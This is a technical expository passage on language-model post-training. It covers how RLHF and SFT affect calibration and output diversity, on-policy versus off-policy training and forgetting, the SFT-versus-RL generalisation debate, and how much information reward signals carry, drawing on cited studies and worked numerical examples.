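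*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the reward term. Maximizing an average reward favours the best-scoring answer, and the penalty only opposes this. By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under the usual penalty every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. That conclusion is true only in the literal sense that no answer's probability falls to zero, since "tea" also keeps a probability of about one in 2.5 billion billion.

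### Confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated model gets 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence right. A model can state its confidence in words, or researchers can infer it from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

Log loss rewards calibration. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to its preferred answer on each of a set of yes-or-no questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce that to 0.673. A reward for good answers need not encourage calibration. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a model that gives its preferred answer 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, while one that always gives it earns 0.60. The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on its preferred answer, even though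 that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for raising or lowering its confidence would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining leaves few of these easy improvements to be made, which is plausible but only partly proven. Their argument also requires that the model be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer.

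To test this, they sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations with models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and most of those were overconfident. Base models were also poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step about maths, but they were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, although it made up much less than 100% of the samples.

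Post-trained models have usually had several kinds of training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. The team therefore also tested three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the SFT version were fairly well calibrated, but the version trained with both SFT and DPO was much worse calibrated.

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that RLHF can make a model miscalibrated, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same problem in GPT-4. The model did about as well on multiple-choice exams after RLHF as before, but its calibration got worse. Later work found the same problem in stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested three ways of asking models how sure they were. Instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than base models on all three, whether or not the prompt used a chat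 format. They also expressed more confidence in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented it as the user's. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2 with its RLHF-trained chat version and finds that the chat version's answers depend more on how a question is worded.

Overconfidence may also have causes other than preferences. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for high scores rewards guessing. SFT can also cause overconfidence, according to research cited in *BaseCal* (2026). Log loss favours calibration on new questions only if the model hasn't memorized its training answers, and developers often train on a small SFT dataset several times, which can lead to memorization.

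*BaseCal* corrects the post-trained model's confidence using signals from the better-calibrated base model, without changing the post-trained model's answers or needing labelled ones. It also lists methods that change the training, including rewards that take confidence into account. Such a reward could subtract the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time would lose 0.24 on average by stating 60% and 0.40 by stating 100%, so accurate confidence would get the higher reward, as it does under log loss.

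### The narrowing of answers

When a user asks Qwen3 for a random weekday, it answers "Wednesday" about 80% of the time, according to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF made models' output less varied, both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3's released checkpoints to find which stages cause this loss of diversity. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

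| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of diversity in both models that went through it. This is consistent with the view that SFT copies its training data, because a faithful copy of narrow data is also narrow. Think's SFT answers came from only two other models. Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT checkpoint, used answers from a wider range of sources, and restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much of what was left. Other models supplied Olmo 3's preference pairs and the reinforcement learning used automatic checks, so these figures show the effect of the methods rather than human taste.

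The RL-Zero models were apparently not trained far enough to test the argument that weak regularization causes collapse. They answered only 50% to 61% of school maths problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their result therefore may not contradict the argument, even though they were trained without a KL penalty.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of instruction following, 57% to 64% in maths, and less than 10% on one programming test. In creative writing, variety is part of what users want. Sixteen stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and sixteen from Think or Instruct to about 2.6, although the later models' wording was more varied. An AI judge still preferred the later models' stories more than 97%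 of the time.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters contribute to the narrowing because people tend to like familiar text. They model the reward as the answer's true value plus $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\alpha$ measures the liking for text that the base model finds likely. RLHF's optimum then becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

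If several answers are equally good, the exponent shifts probability towards those that were already most common. The four good cat names start with probabilities of 0.30 each for Luna and Pepper, 0.20 for Miso and 0.15 for Milo. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6, which leaves Luna and Pepper with nearly 48% each, Miso with 4% and Milo with less than 1%.

To estimate $\alpha$, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more typical answer got a higher rating for helpfulness. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but the size of the effect on a trained model is uncertain because the fit used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. More typical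 text may also be clearer, in which case part of $\alpha$ reflects quality rather than bias.

The hypothesis can't account for all of the narrowing either. When Zhang and colleagues had successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B write poems, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. The larger drop came during SFT, before the model had trained on any preferences.

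A different prompt can recover much of the lost variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several poems together with the probability of each, diversity after DPO was about two-thirds of the base model's, compared with about a quarter when they asked directly. But asking for probabilities may not be what restores the variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many valid answers, asking for up to 100 answers to each. GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers when asked only to list them all and 87% when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92% and 94%, respectively.

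## Whose text is graded: the model's own answers or someone else's

The optimum of a loss is where training would end if it ran to completion. Real runs stop earlier, and how they change the model before then depends on the texts used to compute the gradient. Training is on-policy if the current model wrote those texts and off-policy if they came from another source, such as a web page, a contractor, a different model or a much older checkpoint of the same model.

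The distinction between the model's own answers and someone else's is a matter of degree. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of answers, so by the last step the answers come from a slightly older policy. DPO's pairs sometimes come from the checkpoint where DPO starts, in which case they are on-policy at the first step and become less so as the weights change.

### Three differences between SFT and reinforcement learning

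People comparing SFT with reinforcement learning often confuse where the text comes from with two other properties: whether a judgment can make a text less likely, and whether the signal applies to each token or to a whole answer. The table lists the three separately.

| Method | Source of the text | Can a judgment make it less likely? | What the signal applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Other writers | No | Each token |
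| SFT | Contractors or other models | No | Each token |
| DPO | Usually an earlier checkpoint or other models | Yes | A pair of whole answers |
| PPO | The policy, at most a few steps earlier | Yes | A whole answer, though a value network can divide the credit |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers | The model at the start of the round | No | A whole answer, kept or discarded |
| On-policy distillation | The current policy | Yes | Each token |

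Fine-tuning on filtered answers is also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program discards those that fail a check, and ordinary SFT trains the model on the rest.

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the "student") writes an answer, and a stronger "teacher" model computes probabilities for the next token at every position. In a common version, each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student assigned a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher assigns it 0.2, the advantage is log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1, so training makes that token less likely in that context.

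A teacher model can also be used off-policy, on text the student did not write. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that learned both off-policy and on-policy from a larger one, Muse Spark. For the first 95% of pretraining, Muse Glimmer was trained to match Muse Spark's token probabilities on existing documents. After SFT, Muse Spark again supplied token probabilities, this time for text that Muse Glimmer had written.

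### How errors build up

A model trained only on other people's text must still continue its own text when someone uses it. An expert's solution rarely contains an error such as "17 × 6 = 112" followed by a correction, so a model that makes this error has to write the rest of its answer in a context unlike those in its training data.

Suppose the model has a one in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each token. If it recovers at once, an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 0.1 bad tokens on average. If it never recovers, every token after the first mistake is also bad, and the average is about 48. For an answer of 2,000 tokens, the averages are 0.2 and 187. While mistakes remain rare, the number of bad tokens grows in proportion to the answer's length if the model recovers, and roughly in proportion to the square of the length if it doesn't.

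Real models fall between these extremes, partly because web pages also contain mistakes and corrections. On-policy training supplies more of the missing contexts because the model trains on text that includes its own mistakes. After a mistake, a teacher's probabilities can favour a continuation that corrects it, while a single low score indicates only that the answer as a whole was poor.

Meta gives this as a reason for using on-policy distillation, and reports that adding it between SFT and reinforcement learning consistently improved the later stage's results. But distillation also brings in knowledge from a stronger model, so we can't attribute the improvement to the source of the text alone.

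### Own text or negative examples?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO on maths, chemistry and tool use by training dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. As the models improved at the new task, those trained with GRPO kept nearly the same scores on six unrelated benchmarks. The scores of those trained with SFT fell, most sharply after training on maths. A later experiment in the paper separated the effect of the text's source from the effect of using negative examples.

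GRPO differs from SFT both in using the model's own answers and in pushing bad answers down. To find out which mattered, the team tested all four combinations on the chemistry questions:

| Source of the text | Without negative examples | With negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Other sources | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

The two on-policy methods, GRPO and REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, behaved much alike, and so did SFT and SimPO. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the other two with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model, and they forgot less. Because this form of REINFORCE ignores wrong answers and SimPO makes wrong answers less likely, the results are good evidence against the idea that negative examples protect old abilities, which Lai and others had proposed at about the same time.

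Training a model on its own text keeps it closer to where it started. Suppose a model solves an equation by factoring 30% of the time and by the standard formula 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60%. Keeping only its correct answers gives a distribution of 75% factoring and 25% formula. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is log(1/0.4), or 0.92, the lowest possible for any distribution that is always correct. If the reference solutions all use the formula instead, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3. If they all use a method the model would have chosen once in a thousand attempts, it is 6.9, even though all three policies solve the equation every time.

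Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with such rewards ends at the closest fully correct policy. They then tested whether distance determines forgetting, using a small network that could be trained to completion. Shown a handwritten digit, the network could name any odd digit if it was odd, or any even digit if it was even, so many different policies were fully correct. The KL divergence on this task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognising clothes, compared with 71% in the language models.

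The team also calculated which correct labels would change the small network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so SFT does not have to cause more forgetting if someone can find labels close to what the model would have produced.

The theorem concerns the divergence from the new policy to the old one, but in the measurements the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence from the old policy to the new. The two predicted forgetting almost equally well in the digit experiment, where the theorem's version explained 93% of the variation.

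### How fresh the text has to be

Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between SFT and GRPO in larger models, again with automatically checked answers. For SFT, they used correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on the task it trained on, and how many it lost on average on the other tasks, which included maths and safety tests. A negative loss is a small improvement.

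| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
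| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with plain REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO in most cases, but they also forgot little. The most likely cause of the low forgetting is therefore training on the model's own answers.

But the answers also had to be recent. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began. When Llama 3.2 1B trained on general knowledge this way, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 for SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 for GRPO. By Shenfeld and colleagues' reasoning, training on the model's own earlier answers should have done little damage, because they are a sample from the closest fully correct distribution. But the trained model's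 KL divergence from the starting model was 39.3, against 4.1 for GRPO, so the run did not end near the distribution that had produced its data.

One possible reason is that REINFORCE's average step is zero once every newly sampled answer earns a reward of 1, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. SFT on a stored file keeps training on the same texts, so it goes on fitting their particular wording. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT on the model's own stored answers, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task.

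Generating new answers at the start of each epoch worked much better. Two Qwen models trained this way on instruction following and general knowledge matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task, with little or no forgetting. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit without generating new text for every gradient step.

These results also weaken the claim that KL divergence alone determines forgetting. Across all of Chen and colleagues' models, methods and tasks, the two had a correlation of only 0.52. For example, when Qwen 2.5 1.5B was trained on general knowledge, its KL divergence was three times as high with the larger model's answers as with its own stored ones (9.2 against 3.0), but it lost slightly fewer points on other tasks (11.9 against 14.0).

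### Forgetting under human preferences

Both of these studies rewarded answers that a program could check. InstructGPT used human preferences instead. When prompts included worked examples, PPO lowered the largest model's reading scores far more than SFT had. PPO trains on the policy's own answers, so on-policy training alone does not prevent forgetting.

The type of reward may explain part of the difference. When the reward is either 1 or 0, many policies get a perfect score, and on-policy training can settle on one close to the starting model. A reward model gives nearly every answer a different score, so without a penalty the best policy would produce only the top-scoring answer, however unlikely it was at the start. If that answer began with a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence from the starting model would be 13.8 nats. RLHF therefore depends on its KL penalty to keep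 the policy close, but in InstructGPT even a much stronger penalty did not prevent the losses in performance.

Chen and colleagues checked whether models could still chat after training on their three tasks. Before this training, an AI judge preferred Llama 3.1 8B's answers to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. That rate was 0% after SFT on arithmetic puzzles and 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzles. So reinforcement learning on checked answers can preserve conversational ability, but this is not evidence that training on human preferences preserves other abilities.

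Off-policy training can also satisfy the preferences well, as DPO did with stored preference pairs in Rafailov and colleagues' comparison with PPO. The evidence that on-policy text reduces forgetting comes from training in which answers were checked, and the advantage of on-policy text in RLHF is less certain.

### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

In 2025, Chu and others made the broader claim that models trained with SFT tend to memorise their training data, while reinforcement learning improves performance on new kinds of problem as well as familiar ones. The claim became a slogan, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Two replies from late 2026 address whether the difference comes from the method or the data.

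*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using the same prompts and automatic check for both. Each problem had a single number as its answer, such as the median of a range of integers after several filters and transformations. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without SFT, and trained a small set of added weights. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning got 27 tuning runs, while GRPO used one fixed recipe. The table gives the percentage of 300 new problems solved.

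| Training prompts | Before training | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy problems | 67.3 | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| 100 problems of mixed difficulty | 67.3 | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| The 73 mixed problems that the base model sometimes solved | 67.3 | 66.9 | 77.8 |

In the first two rows, each method also had the same budget of 19,200 sampled answers. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps every correct answer, so easy problems make up most of its data. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 answers it kept were to hard problems. GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that are all correct, so it stops training on problems the model has mastered. By the end of training on the mixed set, 61% to 70% of its groups gave no signal.

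Chaudhry then had the model write new fine-tuning answers in each of three rounds. This raised the score on the 73 problems from 66.9 to 70.1, recovering about 30% of the gap to GRPO. The 3.2-point gain is only slightly larger than the variation of up to 2.3 points from evaluating the same model on a different machine. GRPO generated new answers 300 times and also learned from wrong ones, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages. Earlier studies by Xiong and others and by Samineni and others had found filtered fine-tuning close to GRPO, but they generated new answers at every iteration. Their results are compatible with Chaudhry's if generating new answers frequently accounts for much of the remaining gap.

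This experiment measured performance mainly on new problems of the same kind. Chaudhry drew no conclusion from a harder set, because the GRPO-trained model's answers there often ran past the length limit. The results are therefore better evidence about learning efficiency than about memorisation.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested transfer to other subjects more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve general reasoning tasks. GRPO raised the average maths score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the general score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per prompt did about as well as GRPO in maths but worse on the general tasks, which fits the slogan in the paper's title.

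However, the two methods had used very different amounts of data, because GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt. The team enlarged the SFT data in steps:

- About 39,000 correct answers, matching the number GRPO had found, brought the general score to just below GRPO's.
- About 138,000 answers, matching GRPO's total, brought it level or slightly above. Some 98,000 of these were wrong, but SFT trained on them as if they were references.

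Training on wrong answers may have helped because many of them contain correct steps. Larger datasets also included more of the rare solution methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often on the general tasks.

The source of the answers mattered too. With one answer per prompt, answers from a GRPO-trained copy of the same model led to better transfer than answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. At the full size, the best mixture took 90% of its data from the GRPO-trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and it beat GRPO on the general tasks. SFT can therefore work as well as GRPO, but it doesn't save the compute spent on reinforcement learning, which was needed to produce most of the data.

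Answer format may also explain some of the difference in "generalisation". On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the GRPO model scored 45.7 and the model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B answer per prompt scored 1.1. Guessing would score about 10, so the grading program probably could not parse many of the fine-tuned model's answers.

The slogan therefore fairly describes SFT on a small, fixed set of someone else's answers, but not the SFT loss itself. Both replies used checked answers, so neither shows how well RLHF generalises.

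### Answers the model never samples

The main cost of on-policy training is that it can reward only what the model writes. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and GRPO samples eight answers. The group gives a signal only if it contains both right and wrong answers, which happens with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% if $p$ is one half, 57% if $p$ is 0.1, 8% if $p$ is 0.01 and under 1% if $p$ is 0.001. SFT has no such threshold, because a reference answer produces a gradient however unlikely the model was to write it. A reward model's graded scores largely remove the threshold, but the model still needs to sample a good answer.

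In practice it's hard to tell whether a model gives an answer rarely or never. Researchers often report pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem on 0.5% of attempts, its pass@32 is 15%. If training raises the rate to 5%, pass@32 rises to 81%. The model could already solve the problem occasionally, but the increase looks like a new ability. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO made single attempts far more reliable, but given 64 attempts, the base model solved 98% of the problems, slightly more than the GRPO models did.

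Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, offer a way to learn from answers that the model would almost never find, while keeping the training text close to its own. They start from an expert's answer and revise it repeatedly:

1. The model begins to write its own version, with the expert's solution in the prompt.
2. The program cuts the current version $x$ at a random point, and the model writes a new continuation, giving version $x'$.
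3. The program compares how likely the model would be to write each version without the expert's solution, and accepts the new one with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')\,\kappa(x \mid x')}{p(x)\,\kappa(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability without the expert's solution, and $\kappa$ is the probability of proposing one version from the other. If both proposals are equally likely, the program always accepts a version with a higher $p$ than the current one, and accepts a version with a quarter of the current $p$ 25% of the time. After enough repetitions, the versions approach a sample from the distribution of what the model would write if it wrote only correct answers. This is also the closest correct distribution in Shenfeld and colleagues' proof.

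The team used the results for ordinary SFT. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on the new subject and its average on five benchmarks of abilities it already had. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, with the expert's solution added to its prompt.

| Training | Chemistry | Earlier abilities | Medicine | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 59.7 | 35.3 | 59.7 |
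| SFT on expert answers | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 |
| SFT on answers rewritten once | 61.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 50.1 |
| SFT on repeatedly revised answers | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 |

Repeated revision clearly helped in chemistry. In medicine, a single rewrite gave almost all the benefit, and self-distillation scored slightly higher on the new subject. The effect was largest on hard maths problems with Qwen2.5-3B, which solved 31.5% before training. SFT on expert answers lowered this to 24.3%, while GRPO raised it to 45.7% and SFT on revised answers raised it to 49.5%. Applying GRPO to the model trained on revised answers raised it further, to 54.5%.

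The revised answers have to suit the model being trained. Fine-tuning Qwen on answers revised for Olmo worked much worse than the other methods. The medical test is the closest of these experiments to ordinary conversation because an AI judge graded open-ended answers, though for correctness rather than preference.

### Why the reward stages come late

Reinforcement learning would not work on an untrained network, because the network would almost never produce an answer worth rewarding. If it spreads probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular five-token answer is $10^{-25}$. Next-token prediction works from the first step because the text supplies the target. Pretraining makes sensible answers common enough to sample, and SFT makes them the usual response to a prompt. A reward can distinguish better answers from worse ones only after both stages.

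This explains the order of the stages, but not how much pretraining is enough or whether SFT is necessary. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested both by pretraining a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens and running GRPO directly on checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, about a fifth of the amount usually recommended for a model of this size, GRPO raised accuracy on school maths problems from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone did about as well as SFT followed by GRPO, although the model had never trained on a reference solution to these problems.

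These early successes were not reliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds produced no improvement, and the reported figures exclude those runs. The pretraining data was also unusually rich in maths. On harder competition problems, GRPO without SFT did worse than SFT, but adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining closed the gap. This fits the sampling argument, since relevant text makes correct solutions more likely to appear. A model four times as large started from a higher score but did not gain more from GRPO.

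SFT also lowered scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while GRPO hardly changed them. GRPO improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@32 when used without SFT, but after SFT it improved only single-attempt accuracy and slightly reduced pass@32. When the team averaged an SFT update and a GRPO update at every step, the model had the highest pass@32 of any method that used one reference solution per problem. It also kept its general abilities, but its single attempts were less accurate than after SFT or GRPO alone.

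Reinforcement learning can work early but may not be the best use of computing at that point. Bansal and colleagues trained each run until it stopped improving, while Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how to divide a fixed computing budget. They pretrained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

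Pretraining loss predicted the final result with a rank correlation of −0.93 to −0.99, depending on how much reinforcement learning followed. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning brought limited gains when it started from weakly pretrained checkpoints, so with a small budget it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. Similarly, when a language model with a billion weights was tested on maths, checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster and scored higher after reinforcement learning.

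On hard puzzles, the chess models were sometimes very unlikely to sample the correct move. Reinforcement learning sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three. In other positions, the correct move stayed outside the top three and the most likely wrong move became even more likely.

These tests of training order all used problems with checkable answers, and none tried RLHF on an early checkpoint. When people judge the answers, there is also a practical reason to do SFT first, because they need answers worth comparing. A base model may respond to a request with a list of similar requests, and comparing two such lists would teach a reward model little about good answers.

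## How much each signal says and how far it moves the weights

The late stages of training, which learn from rewards and preferences, supply far less information than the stages before them. Information theory measures information in bits. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and an outcome that was certain in advance carries none.

### Bits per example

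If a model gave all 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, the next token would carry $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits. Trained models predict far better. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the usual loss at about one bit per token, or 0.69 in natural logarithms.

A comparison of two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit on average, and less if the outcome is easy to guess. When one answer wins 95% of the time, the average is 0.29 bits. A ranking of nine answers has 9!, or 362,880, possible orders, so it carries at most 18.5 bits on average. The ranking contains 36 pairs, but some add no information, because if A beat B and B beat C, A must rank above C.

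InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four carries at most 4.6 bits, so the whole collection held at most 150,000 bits if every ranking had four answers, and at most 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, if every ranking had nine. The reward model then scored 256,000 sampled answers, but those scores can't contain more information about the labelers' choices than the rankings did. Disagreement between labelers reduces the total further. If all pairs were equally hard, one labeler's choice between two answers would match the majority about 84% of the time and carry 0.36 bits about what the majority prefers.

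The table makes the same rough estimate for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, at one bit per token, per pair or per sampled answer.

| Stage | Examples | Rough limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 6 trillion |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.4 billion tokens | 45 billion |
| SFT for direct answers | 3.4 billion tokens | 3.4 billion |
| Preference stage | 260,000 pairs | 260,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 230,400 sampled answers | 230,000 |

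According to earlier research cited by Thinking Machines, a network can store about two bits per weight, or 14 billion bits for a model with 7 billion weights. The pretraining text contains about 400 times that much information, so the model can't memorise most of it. The preference labels would fit within the model's capacity more than 50,000 times over.

The figure for the preference stage counts only the labels, but in DPO the wording of the stored answers also changes the weights, and it holds far more bits than the label. DPO raises the log-probability of every token in the better answer relative to the worse one. Many of Olmo 3's pairs matched an answer from a large model with one from a very small model, so the label was close to certain in advance and carried almost no information.

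### Useful bits and incidental ones

A signal with more bits is not always better. A worked solution of 200 tokens carries about 200 bits. If its final answer is one of 1,000 equally likely numbers, the answer accounts for about 10 of them. Some of the rest describe the method, while others only reflect wording, such as the author's choice of "so" over "therefore", and the SFT loss trains the model on all of them.

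*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward separates useful information from the incidental. Suppose a policy samples many solutions to a problem and a program marks each one right or wrong. "So" and "therefore" appear about equally often in right and wrong solutions, so over many samples the updates that make these words more or less likely cancel. A sound method appears more often in right solutions, so the updates that favor it add up. SFT usually has one reference answer per problem and nothing to compare it with.

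Thinking Machines make this argument more formally. The REINFORCE update is the advantage times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The policy generated $y$, so the second factor depends on the policy and on chance, and information about what the reward favours can enter only through the advantage. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, one answer supplies at most $\log_2 B$ bits, and it supplies none if the policy fails every time. This limit applies to policy gradients with one score per answer, and other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more. In RLHF the reward model's scores can take many values, so the limit per answer is higher, but the rankings still limit the total.

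### How few trained numbers are enough?

If a reward supplies so little information, a small change to the model should be able to hold it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this testable. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. In the smallest version, called rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so only 8,192 numbers are trainable.

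Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems with a reward for correct answers. Rank-1 LoRA, which trains about three million parameters, reached the same peak accuracy as training all eight billion. This fits the small amount of information in the reward. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, and each answer's reward carries at most one bit, so the run could supply at most 320,000 bits. On a larger and harder set of problems, Qwen3 8B learned at almost the same speed at every rank. In SFT, low-rank LoRA kept up with full training at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, as expected if it had run out of capacity.

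Morris and colleagues went much smaller. Their method relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of channels. Each channel responds to one input pattern, multiplies it by a strength called a singular value, and produces one output pattern. The method takes the two strongest channels of each weight matrix and adds a mixture of them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

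The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the output patterns, strengths and input patterns of those channels. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix, and training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Trained numbers | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
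| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters. The GRPO run trained 13 parameters, which take up 208 bits in 16-bit format. It sampled about 90,000 answers, so even the small amount of information in its rewards was hundreds of times more than those parameters could store.

The 208 bits are unlikely to contain much mathematics. In a second set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training, so a large part of the jump from 76% to 91% may come from the prompt, the answer format or the length of the answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. But the model also improved on harder problems. Its average score over six benchmarks, some of them much harder, rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2 with all 7.6 billion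 weights trained. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

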